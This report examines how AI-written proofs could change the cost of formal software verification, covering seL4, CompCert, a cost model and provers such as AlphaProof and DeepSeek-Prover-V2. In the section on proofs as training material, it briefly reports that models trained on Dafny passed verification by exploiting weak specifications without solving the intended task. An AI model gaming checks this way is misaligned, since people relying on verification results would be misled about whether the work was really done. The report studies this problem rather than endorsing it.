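# AI-written proofs and the cost of formal verification

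## What is a machine-checked proof of software, and why has it been so expensive?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. The system can be a program, a compiler, a chip design or a communication protocol, and the specification is a formal statement of what it must do. Unlike testing, which checks a program only on some inputs, a proof covers every input.

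People write such proofs in proof assistants, programs that hold definitions, theorems and proofs and check that each proof is valid. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that researchers have used these tools to verify software including an operating-system core, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack, but that engineers in industry rarely use them, even when building medical devices and aircraft.

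Machine-checked proofs of software have been expensive because, until recently, experts wrote nearly all of them by hand. Language models have taken over much of that writing since 2024, so it is again unclear whether proofs will stay expensive. The answer depends on what the work consists of, and most of its parts already appear in the proof of a program a few lines long.

### A worked example: the largest number in a list

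Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers, xs, and returns the largest, m. Its specification has two lines:

- Membership: m is an element of xs.
- Bound: every element x of xs satisfies x ≤ m.

Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file for the Dafny verifier, has the same two conditions. Both are needed, because a program that always returned the first element would satisfy membership, and a program that summed the elements' absolute values would satisfy the bound. Together they allow only one answer, because if m and m′ both met them, each would be an element of the list and neither could exceed the other, so they would be equal.

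Whoever writes the specification also has to decide how to handle the empty list, which has no largest element. The Dafny file excludes it with a precondition, a requirement that the caller must meet. Lean's library function for the smallest element, in *Init.Data.List.MinMax*, returns a special value, "none", exactly when the list is empty. Either choice is fine, but the proof does not determine which one to use.

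Now a wrong program:

```
best := 0
for each x in xs:
    if x > best then best := x
return best
```

On [3, 7, 2] it returns 7, and on [−5, 4] it returns 4. On [−5, −2] it returns 0, which is not in the list. The bug appears only when every number in the list is negative. A tester who tries prices, ages or distances will never see it, and random lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, would trigger it about once in a thousand tries. An exercise from RISC, a symbolic-computation institute in Austria, asks students to verify this same algorithm. They can, because a program is correct only relative to a specification, and the one in the exercise allows only non-negative numbers.

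The program below does meet the two lines above. The notation a :: rest means a list whose first element is a and whose remaining elements are rest.

```
largest [a]         = a
largest (a :: rest) = let m = largest rest
                      in if a ≥ m then a else m
```

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. For a one-element list [a], the result is a, which is in the list, and a ≤ a. For a longer list, suppose the function works on rest, so that m is an element of rest and no element of rest exceeds m. There are two cases.

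- If a ≥ m, the result is a. It is in the list. Any other element x satisfies x ≤ m ≤ a, so the bound holds.
- If a < m, the result is m. It is in rest, hence in the whole list. The new element a is smaller than m, and the others were already no larger than m.

Every non-empty list can be built from a one-element list by adding numbers to the front, so the argument covers all of them, even though there are infinitely many. The argument contains six small claims, two for the one-element list and two for each of the two cases of a longer list. Each claim is a proof obligation, a statement that must be proved for the verification to succeed.

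The same method fails on the wrong program. We can't claim that best is an element of the list throughout the loop, because best starts at 0, which may not be in the list. The weaker claim that best is either 0 or an element of the list does hold throughout the loop, but it doesn't prove that best is in the list at the end.

### Who writes the proof, and what checks it

In a proof assistant, a person writes a proof script, usually a list of commands called tactics. For the example, these would amount to "do induction on the list", "split on whether a ≥ m" and "chain these two inequalities". Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes how Rocq uses the script to build a complete proof internally, which a small kernel then re-checks. Only the kernel's check matters. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds, even if the script is ugly or uses buggy search procedures,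 and whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the right one. If the specification had omitted the membership line, the kernel would have accepted a proof that the program adding up absolute values met the specification. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, but that no proof covers. It includes the kernel, the specification, and the mathematical description of how the programming language behaves.

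Automatic verifiers divide the work differently. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus does a similar job for Rust programs. The programmer writes the code and its specification side by side. The tool turns them into logical formulas called proof obligations, and a program called a solver tries to prove these without help. Dafny's starter guide describes this as a trade in which the programmer has to get the annotations right and the tool then proves that the code matches them.

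For loops, the programmer has to help the solver by supplying a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For the maximum, the invariant is "best is one of the first k elements, and none of the first k elements exceeds best." Course notes in University of Scranton's *SE 504 Spring 2025* (2025) derive it almost mechanically, by replacing the length of the array in the specification with the loop counter k. When k equals that length, the invariant is the same as the specification. The invariant serves the same purpose as the induction hypothesis in the hand proof.

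With that hint, a solver can verify the maximum function without further help. On large programs the solver can run out of time, and the programmer then adds hints until verification succeeds. The solver is also part of the trusted base, because Dafny does not normally have a small kernel check the solver's results.

### What the first large proofs cost

The standard example of a verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified seL4 with Isabelle because interactive proof, unlike the automatic methods of the time, was not limited to particular properties or to systems with a manageable number of states.

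The proof related three descriptions of the microkernel, from most to least abstract: a specification of what each system call does, a detailed executable specification that a tool generated from a Haskell prototype, and the C code. It established refinement between the levels, meaning that each level allows everything the level below it can do. The C code therefore never crashes, enters an infinite loop or dereferences a null pointer, provided that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and some 600 lines of assembler are correct.

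The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, counting libraries and generated proofs, and about 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work per line of C. By the stricter count of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, which raises the proof-to-code ratio (lines of proof per line of verified code) to about 27. Designing and writing the microkernel, including a prototype, took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much work.

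Tests and early use had found 16 defects in the C implementation before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were typos, and a good number of those typos could have crashed the system or opened a security hole.

The seL4 team did not consider this expensive, and their comparison is fair. Klein (2014) puts the whole effort at $362 per line of code, against a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for one of the upper certification levels of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, which demands less than the seL4 proof provides. The team also estimated that a second microkernel of the same kind would need 8 person-years, twice what a standard cost model gives for ordinary engineering with no assurance. That estimate is a projection by people who already had the tools and the training. The comparison with certification also has little bearing on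 ordinary software, whose makers never pay certification prices.

CompCert, a compiler that translates a large subset of C into machine instructions, took less work. Its theorem is that whenever compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. Leroy reports that the first version took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. Of those lines, 14% are the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the languages involved and 76% are the correctness proof, which is between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler.

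Part of the gap with seL4 comes from method. Leroy wrote the compiler inside Rocq, in a simple functional language that the proof assistant can reason about directly, while the seL4 team had to reason about hand-optimised C. He also avoided proving some parts of the compiler. To assign variables to processor registers, CompCert runs an unverified program and checks its answer with a small checker, and only the checker has a proof. The compiler has grown a good deal since. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to port it to Lean, counts 149,038 lines of Rocq in the ported modules.

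When the seL4 team first compiled their verified microkernel with the verified compiler, the kernel crashed. Klein explains that the instructions for the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces into one file, relied on behavior of another compiler that the C standard does not guarantee. Neither proof covered the linker, which was part of the trusted base.

### Where the effort went

The cost of a verification falls into five parts: modelling the system, writing the specification, finding the proof, checking it, and maintaining it.

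The first step is modelling. Before anyone can prove a fact about a C program, someone has to define, inside the proof assistant, what C programs do when a number overflows or a pointer is null. In an interview with ETAPS, a group of software-science conferences, Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, named a realistic definition of C as a first challenge of the project. For seL4, modelling was part of the 9 person-years spent on language frameworks, proof tools and libraries, and the published figures do not separate it from the tools. Later projects could reuse much of this work.

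Writing the abstract specification of seL4 took about 4 person-months, under 2% of the total effort. That probably understates the work of getting the specification right, because much of it was done during the proof and counted as proof effort. The proof between the abstract and executable specifications led to about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes fixed errors in the algorithms or the design.

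Finding the proof took 11 person-years, 8 of them on the step from the abstract to the executable specification and 3 on the step down to C. Klein and colleagues report that 80% of the work on the first step went into invariants. The maximum function needs only one invariant, about a single variable, while seL4 needed over 150, many of them dependent on each other. A typical one holds that in a doubly linked list (a chain of records that each point both forward and back) every back pointer leads to the right record. This is easy to state, but every operation in the microkernel that writes to memory could in principle break it. The team therefore had to prove that each operation preserves every invariant, even where the code breaks one for a few instructions and then restores it.

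Checking the proofs took people almost no effort because a machine does it. The seL4 team set up a system that re-ran the proofs after every change to the code and reported which ones had broken.

The effort of proof maintenance, which means repairing a proof after the code changes, depended much less on how much code had changed than on how many invariants the change affected. Small local optimisations took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. A new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of re-verification, about 32% of all proof effort up to then. A new kind of access token for replies between programs changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year, 17% of the original proof effort, because the tokens appeared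 and vanished in circumstances that the existing invariants had ruled out. At least some of this time is already included in the 11 person-years, since the microkernel was changing while the team was still proving it.

When people did the work, finding the proof took over half of the person-years at seL4. At CompCert, proofs made up three quarters of the lines, though lines are only a rough guide to hours. Few people could do this work. Kleppmann offers what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He argues that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway. He predicts that AI will reverse that calculation by making the proofs cheap to find.

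## What would it mean for verification to keep pace with AI capability?

Kleppmann's prediction is about the cost of proofs, but AI has also made the code that needs them cheaper to write. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It compiles the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and when he wrote, nobody was verifying it. The first version of CompCert, including its proof, took experts several person-years. De Moura, who created Lean, expects the gap between the code AI writes and the code anyone can vouch for to grow "unless verification scales with generation".

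The relevant measure is the cost of verifying an artifact (a program, compiler, chip design or AI system) divided by the cost of producing it. If this ratio holds steady or falls as AI improves and people use it to build larger artifacts, verification keeps pace, a case called symmetric scaling in this report. If the ratio rises, verification falls behind, even though any program that stays the same size gets cheaper to verify every year.

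### A small cost model

The model below is an illustration, not a published law. Let n be the size of the artifact, say in lines of code.

- Producing it costs q·n, where q is the price of one line.
- Proving it correct costs p·k·n^b + H. Here k·n^b is the amount of proof work, and p is the price of one unit of that work. The constant k sets the general level of difficulty. The size exponent b sets how fast proof work grows with size. H is the cost of the work that people still do, such as deciding what the specification should be.

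Dividing the second cost by the first gives

ratio = (p·k/q)·n^(b−1) + H/(q·n)

When the same AI writes the code and the proof, p and q fall together as AI gets cheaper, so p/q stays the same and the first term doesn't change. That term is constant at any artifact size if b = 1, but it grows with the artifact if b is above 1, however cheap AI becomes.

The seL4 proof illustrates why b might exceed 1. Its team had to show that every operation in the microkernel preserves every invariant. If the code doubles, and the operations and invariants double with it, there are four times as many pairs to check, so b = 2. If the new code affects only its own invariants, the work doubles, so b = 1. Which case better describes real systems is an empirical question.

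For some numbers, take the compiler's 100,000 lines at $20,000, or 20 cents a line. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that proving it would also cost $20,000 of AI work, and leave H out for now. Then AI becomes ten times cheaper and someone builds an artifact of a million lines. Production still costs $20,000, because ten times as many lines each cost a tenth as much. The proof costs this much:

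| Size exponent b | Growth in proof work | Proof cost after one such step | Proof cost after two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 times | $20,000 (unchanged) | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | about 32 times | about $63,000 (3.2 times higher) | $200,000 |
| 2 | 100 times | $200,000 (10 times higher) | $2,000,000 |

After two steps with b = 2, the owner pays $2 million to verify an artifact that cost $20,000 to write. Had the artifact stayed at 100,000 lines, the first step would have cut the proof cost to $2,000 whatever the value of b, because the exponent raises the cost only when the artifact grows.

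The assumption that p and q fall together may be wrong. AI took up coding before it took up proofs, so the cost of proof has yet to fall as far as the cost of code. Kleppmann also gives a reason to think that proofs suit language models especially well. A hallucinated proof step does no harm because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, whereas ordinary code has no such checker.

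If p falls once by a factor of F relative to q, the ratio returns to its old level only after the artifact has grown by a factor of F^(1/(b−1)). After a tenfold fall, that takes hundredfold growth at b = 1.5 but only tenfold growth at b = 2. After a 10,000-fold fall, it would take 10,000-fold growth at b = 2. At b = 1.5 it would take growth by a factor of a hundred million, so the exponent would hardly matter in practice.

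The ratio of verification to code can be steady and still be high. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, an essay that expects verification to become many orders of magnitude cheaper, compares proof with the most thorough testing. SQLite has about 155,000 lines of C and 92 million lines of tests, or almost 600 lines of test per line of program, while seL4 has about 23 lines of proof per line of C. A line of test and a line of proof don't cost the same, so these ratios are a poor guide to the money involved. But they suggest that a project that cares enough about correctness will accept a large multiple, as long as it doesn't keep growing. Very few projects care that much, as the essay concedes.

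### What happens to the human part

Suppose H adds $10,000 in the compiler example, half the cost of production, for a few weeks of an engineer's time. At a million lines, with AI ten times cheaper, production still costs $20,000, so if H is fixed, it is still half.

If H grows in proportion to n, an artifact ten times larger needs $100,000 of human work, five times its production cost. Another tenfold increase in size raises the human work to $1 million, fifty times the production cost. Verification falls behind even if b is 1 and the proofs are free, because the price of code is falling and the wages of the people who write specifications are not. In this example, symmetric scaling requires H to stay constant while the artifact grows a hundredfold, which is a demanding condition.

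How much specification a larger program needs depends on what makes it large. A compression library may grow with optimisations while its main requirement, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, stays one line long. De Moura describes a shortcut for such cases, using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. But an office application that grows tenfold probably has about ten times as many behaviours that someone must decide they want.

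H also limits how far the absolute effort of verification can fall. If every part of the seL4 verification except writing the abstract specification had taken no effort, the total would have fallen by a factor of at most 60, and by less once the specification work done during the proof is counted.

### Proofs that no price buys

The formula assumes that one can always buy more proof. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, reports that after a summer of what he considers astonishing improvements in automated proving, a user can pay various companies for "a decent chance" of getting a machine-written correctness proof that no person can follow. If one attempt costs $100 and succeeds half the time, a proof costs $200 on average. At a success rate of 1%, it costs $10,000. At a success rate of zero, no amount of money buys a proof and p·k·n^b is meaningless, which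 is the threshold effect.

Helwer adds that correctness theorems about systems are usually "shallow but broad", meaning they need many tedious steps and little deep mathematics. This helps buyers because an agent can keep the proof obligations it has already proved. It therefore doesn't have to succeed at thousands of them in one go, and the threshold depends on the hardest one. But one obligation that the model can't prove leaves the whole theorem unproved, and a larger system is more likely to contain one.

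The mathematician John D. Cook ran into the threshold with a small problem. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to prove in Lean a general version of the school method of splitting a fraction into simpler ones. He deliberately gave no help beyond pasting back the error messages. After 11 rounds he had a file that Lean accepted, but five steps were marked "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Claude offered to remove three of the "sorry" markers, but the new code failed, and Cook hit his session limit. Another of his trials, on formulas for rotations in space, needed only four rounds. A persistent agent might well have filled the gaps in the first proof, but until it succeeds, the buyer has paid for attempts and doesn't have a proof.

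A program's size is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, Pressler gives a program of about ten lines that takes an even number greater than 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if it finds none. All its loops count down, so it always finishes, and its only arithmetic is subtraction. Yet proving that it never crashes (assuming it can handle numbers of any size) would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which had been open for 270 years when he wrote. A program built around a famous open problem is bound to be hard to verify, but Pressler points out that we know this one is hard only because Goldbach happened to state the conjecture, and nothing in the code shows it. Still, nobody can explain why the Goldbach program would never crash, whereas most programmers can say roughly why their own code works, and that explanation is usually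 the outline of a proof.

### The case for cheap proof

Kleppmann and de Moura both expect p to collapse. In December 2025, Kleppmann thought that a specialist still had to guide the AI but that the process could become fully automatic within a few years. He suspected that the obstacle would then be cultural, because engineers would have to notice that formal methods had become practical. De Moura says that the obstacle "has always been cost" and that proof is becoming practical at scale.

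His main evidence comes from zlib, a widely used compression library. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude, with no special training in theorem proving and little human guidance, convert the library to Lean and prove that decompression undoes compression at every compression level. AI Engineer (2026) reports on its page for a conference talk that the work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. De Moura points out that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system because it runs one step at a time and has a clean written standard. The result shows that p can be very low for a program of this kind, but it can't be used to estimate b because it covers only one program size.

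The largest claimed reduction in the work of formalisation comes from John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). OpenAI had just announced a 166-page proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, together with a version in Lean. Cook starts from a 2005 rule of thumb by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI took 17 hours, so by this estimate the time fell by about four orders of magnitude.

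I doubt the comparison can bear that weight.

The 132,800 hours are human labour, while the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many machines may have been running. A reader who replied to Cook put the computing bill at $1–2 million, without giving a source, and equated it with roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that figure, the cost fell about tenfold. The factor of 20 is also Cook's supposition. In the model, a tenfold fall in p has a very different effect from a 10,000-fold fall. At b = 2, growth in size cancels the tenfold fall as soon as artifacts are ten times larger.

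De Moura also makes a claim about b. He argues that if each component carries a proof against a shared specification, the whole system is correct by construction, and nobody has to re-examine the insides of the components. A system of n lines, divided into components of s lines each, has n/s components. Each costs p·k·s^b to prove, so together they cost p·k·s^(b−1)·n, which for a fixed s is proportional to n, whatever b is inside a component. With b = 2, proving a million-line system in components of 1,000 lines would take a thousandth of the work of proving it undivided. On this view, symmetric scaling is within reach for the machine's share of the work, provided that the components can be kept separate.

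### The case that specification becomes the bottleneck

Many sceptics accept that p will fall but say that H is what matters. One reader replied to Cook that the practical bottleneck "moves rather than disappears". On this view, the expensive human work is specifying the right thing. In the Hacker News thread *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), which discusses Kleppmann's post, the commenter joegibbs objected that people don't know exactly what they want. A formally verified application could still seem thoroughly buggy to its users, and fewer people can read a formal specification than can write code.

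Kleppmann predicted that the challenge would move to defining the specification, and he counted this as progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. But once AI writes the proofs, H should be compared with the effort of producing the code, which has also fallen.

The strongest version of the argument that missing specifications limit verification comes from Galois, a company that sells formal verification. Its article *Specifications Don't Exist* proposes that, given a good specification, verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive". The field's success stories are compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries, which have good specifications. Most other software has none, and the article argues that for much of it no precise and coherent specification can be written. If proofs become cheap, its author expects people to verify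 every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck. In the model, this is a threshold effect in H, because no amount of human work would produce a complete specification for a web browser. Partial specifications remain possible, and the article recommends finding better ways to write them.

H depends on p, though. The reader who told Cook that the bottleneck moves also said that cheap proofs make it easier to revise the statement and try again, which shrinks the gap. De Moura similarly says that wrong assumptions show up as proof obligations that nobody can discharge. The seL4 specifications improved this way over years of human work. If an agent can try a revised statement overnight, the human part should take less work too. But the zlib theorem covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a bound the AI chose because it made the proof go through. Someone still has to read the theorem,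 notice the bound and decide whether it matters.

### The case that complexity outruns proof

Pressler disputes b. He writes, "Someone must pay the complexity price, and if it's not the computer, it's us." He wrote before language models could do this work, but the limits he describes are mathematical and apply to people and machines alike.

He contradicts de Moura on composition, saying that correctness does not decompose. He cites a 2005 paper on systems built from several finite-state machines, which are programs with a limited set of possible states. The paper examines whether some method could make the work of verification grow explosively only with the number of components, so that a system of a few large ones would stay manageable. It concludes that probably none can. The Goldbach program is a small example. One of its two functions tests whether a number is prime, and it is easy to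 specify and prove correct. The other uses it in three simple lines, and nobody can verify the result. In a thread about de Moura's essay on the programmers' forum Lobsters, one commenter also called the composition claim a mistake.

A further result is worse for the model because it casts doubt on the formula itself. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that, unless NP and coNP are the same (most theorists believe these two classes of problems are different), some true statements even in the simplest logic have no short proof, meaning one whose length is bounded by a fixed power of the statement's length. For such statements, proof work grows faster than n^b for any b, and a better prover can't help because no short proof exists.

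These worst-case results show that no method can work efficiently for every program. They don't show that the programs people want are among the hard ones, and there is some evidence that they aren't. Helwer notes that a tool that explores every possible state of a distributed system can become impractical when the system grows from three computers to five. A proof can avoid this. De Moura describes Veil, a verifier built on Lean, whose developers proved two key properties of the consensus protocol Rabia for any number of computers. The effort such a proof takes depends on how complicated the argument is, not on the number of states.

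The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. De Moura needs components with clean interfaces, and Pressler agrees that people who verify software by proof write the program and the proof together, often severely restricting the program to make the proof possible. A co-author of the physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar argument about AI safety in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical post. He argues that nobody has to verify general software, because engineers can design their systems for verification. Building only such systems would keep b low. The seL4 team could design their system this way, but a small change such as the new access token still took them about a person-year. Developers who can get unverified code for 20 cents a line have much less reason to accept the restrictions.

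## How do language models write proofs?

The price of proof work, p in the cost model, depends on how many attempts a language model needs before the checker accepts one, and on what each attempt costs. Both have changed with the design of the provers. Early provers predict one tactic at a time and search among the possibilities. Later ones write whole proofs and are trained on whether the checker accepts them. The newest are proof agents, which search a project, write a proof, run the checker and revise.

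### One tactic at a time

At every point in a proof, the proof assistant displays the proof state, meaning the goals that remain and the facts available for proving them. A tactic turns one proof state into another, or fails with an error message. *Proof Automation with Large Language Models* (Lu, Delaware and Zhang, 2024) walks through a six-tactic Rocq proof that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers. Induction on n replaces this goal with two. The first is the case n = 0, which a routine tactic proves. The second is to prove that (1 + n) + m = m + (1 + n), given that n + m = m + n. Simplifying turns the left side into 1 + (n + m), and rewriting with the given fact turns it into 1 + (m + n), which equals m + (1 + n) by a library theorem.

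The simplest way to write a proof with a language model is to show it the proof state and ask for the next tactic. The model is often wrong, so a program around it keeps a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. When a path fails, the program goes back and tries another.

In *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) built such a program, COPRA, around GPT-4, without any extra training on proofs. One of their examples is the claim that if x is even, so is x·x, stated in Lean as a fact about remainders after division by 2. GPT-4 first tried to substitute the known fact (x has remainder 0) into the goal. Lean rejected this step because the goal contained the remainder of x·x, not of x. GPT-4 then tried a library lemma that didn't fit, and Lean rejected that too. Using the error messages, GPT-4 next applied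 the rule that the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, and after that the original substitution worked.

With at most 60 queries per problem, COPRA proved 26.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalised high-school competition problems. GPT-4 alone, with a single attempt at the whole proof, proved 13.5%. Thakur and colleagues also tried COPRA on CompCert, but the cost of GPT-4 limited them to 118 of 501 theorems. Their sample included all 98 theorems that an earlier prover, Proverbot9001, had already proved, so a success rate on it would overstate how well any prover does on the full set.

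Google DeepMind (2024) announced the best-known tactic-by-tactic prover, AlphaProof, in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, described its method sixteen months later. AlphaProof replaces the general chatbot with a network of 3 billion parameters, trained for this search. The network reads a proof state and returns tactics worth trying, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. From each state s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

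Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already followed it, and N(s) is the total for all tactics from that state. The settings c(s) and τ control how widely the search explores. Q equals γ^(d−1), where d is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a discount factor below 1, so Q is 1 when one step remains and falls as d grows. The other term is large for a probable tactic that the search has rarely followed, and it shrinks each time the search follows that tactic. The search therefore favours short proofs but still tries tactics it has rarely followed.

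When a tactic splits a goal into several, the prover has to prove all of them. AlphaProof then works on whichever unproved part looks hardest, and counts steps only along the longest branch. If one part needs three steps and the other five, it estimates five steps rather than eight. Hubert and colleagues chose this way of counting because it encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

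AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 pairs of proof state and tactic from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. After that it learned from its own attempts, as DeepMind's earlier systems had learned Go and chess. Unlike a board game, which always starts from the same position, this training needed a great many different statements to prove. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, several times each, which gave around 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network trained on the successes. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took another 100,000.

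For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after receiving the problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and the network trained on those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, training for two to three days on each, but did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned DeepMind 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

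AlphaProof proved more problems when given more computing, but roughly doubling its success rate took 360,000 times as much. On a held-out set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, it proved 27.9% with two minutes on one TPU per problem, and 56.1% with 500 TPU-days per problem.

### Whole proofs, with the checker as judge

A prover can also write the entire script in one go and run the checker only at the end. It loses the feedback after each step but can plan the whole argument. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a Lean prover of this kind in five steps:

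1. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, reasons about a theorem in ordinary language. It then writes a sketch in Lean, a sequence of intermediate claims, each marked "sorry" in place of a proof.
2. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, tries to prove each claim, using the earlier ones as assumptions.
3. When it proves all of them, the pieces make a complete proof, and the team attaches DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to it. This produced hundreds of worked solutions to problems that the small model could not solve whole.
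4. The full model, with 671 billion parameters, learns from these solutions and from a larger stock of plain proofs. The team had collected the plain proofs in rounds, each time letting the current model attempt unsolved problems and adding whatever Lean accepted to the training data.
5. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems at a time. Lean checks them, and each proof earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.

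The last step uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the 32 attempts at a problem with one another. If eight pass, training makes proofs like those eight more likely and proofs like the other 24 less likely. If all 32 pass, or none do, there is nothing to compare, so the team kept only problems that were hard for the model but within its reach.

The finished prover solved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. The last increase took 256 times as many attempts. At an average of about 6,750 tokens per attempt, a problem still unsolved after 8,192 attempts has used about 55 million tokens, which is another example of the threshold effect. The prover solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the same competition as AlphaProof's held-out set.

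Whole-proof generation won out over tree search because of its simplicity rather than its scores. Any language model that can write text can attempt it, and the checker only has to accept or reject a file. The strongest tree search that Ren and colleagues list for miniF2F had reached about 71%, but AlphaProof, which also uses tree search, reached 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem in results that appeared seven months later. On AlphaProof's Putnam set, it proved 27.9% of problems at that budget, against 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different corrected versions of miniF2F and AlphaProof was trained on a scale that, as Hubert and colleagues admit, few academic groups could afford.

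That made it easy for others to build on, and progress was fast. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Goedel-Prover, a smaller open model, generated up to 25,600 candidate proofs for a hard problem. A later system, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, compared with about 7% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

### Why proofs make good training material

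Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's output. A person or another model usually scores an essay or a mathematical argument in English, and the model in training can learn to get high scores from either without being right. In Lean, the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step is valid. It works without human labels and gives the same result every time.

The supply of exercises is also nearly unlimited. The translations that AlphaProof trained on were often wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the final translator produced a faithful Lean version 60% of the time. This hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. Ren and colleagues got more exercises from the intermediate claims in their sketches. These claims are easier to prove than the full theorems, so they gave the model successful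 proofs to learn from.

Failed attempts are also useful, especially if the model can try again, because a proof assistant reports which step failed and why. For example, it may report that a lemma proves m = n when the goal is n = m. A test suite, by contrast, may show only that a program's output was wrong, not which line caused the error.

However, the kernel's check is useful only if the theorem states what was intended. Tan trained models to write verified programs in Dafny, and the share that passed verification rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications without solving the intended task. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This is a smaller problem in competition mathematics, because people have usually settled what the statement should say.

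### Why software is harder to learn

Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, such as integers, polynomials and inequalities, and Mathlib defines nearly all of them. Hubert and colleagues consider this a limit on what AlphaProof has shown. Software projects, however, define their own concepts. A proof about the seL4 microkernel concerns its data structures and invariants, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't rely on recall.

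A language model also has to find the relevant lemmas in a large body of existing proof. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seL4 proof has more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems, and a typical one depends on long chains of others spread across many files. CertiKOS, another verified operating-system kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. Two goals that look almost alike may need different tactics because different facts are in scope. Earlier language-model provers often proved fewer than 30% of mid-level lemmas from seL4 and from FSCQ, a verified file system.

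Software verification also has few example proofs to learn from. CoqGym, a widely used collection of Rocq proofs, holds 71,000 proofs from 123 projects, according to *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025). AlphaProof had more than a thousand times as many statements to practise on. Translating textbooks cannot make up the difference, because software has no equivalent stock of problems stated in careful English. For competition problems, for example, COPRA could first ask GPT-4 for an informal proof as a guide, but the CompCert theorems came with no informal statements.

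Helwer observed that software proofs tend to be tedious rather than deep, and tedium is less of an obstacle to a machine than to a person. A model mainly needs a way to find the right lemma among thousands and to correct small mistakes.

### From repair rules to agents

Lu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to prove 579 theorems from Verdi, a Rocq project about distributed systems, and sorted the 520 errors by hand. In half of them, the model had applied a lemma or hypothesis whose conclusion didn't match the goal. Another 15% referred to a lemma or hypothesis that didn't exist. GPT-3.5 often got the overall plan right but the details wrong. It usually used induction where it was appropriate, for example, but then made mistakes in the individual cases.

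The PALM system lets the model write a complete proof script and then repairs it with preset rules, one for each common type of error. If a rule can't repair a step, PALM passes the goal to CoqHammer, a tool that translates it for an external solver. Such solvers are good at small goals but don't normally do induction, so the solver and the model complement each other. PALM proved 40.4% of 10,842 theorems from CoqGym, the best result on that collection in 2024. GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7%, and three earlier provers proved between 14.4% and 22.9%.

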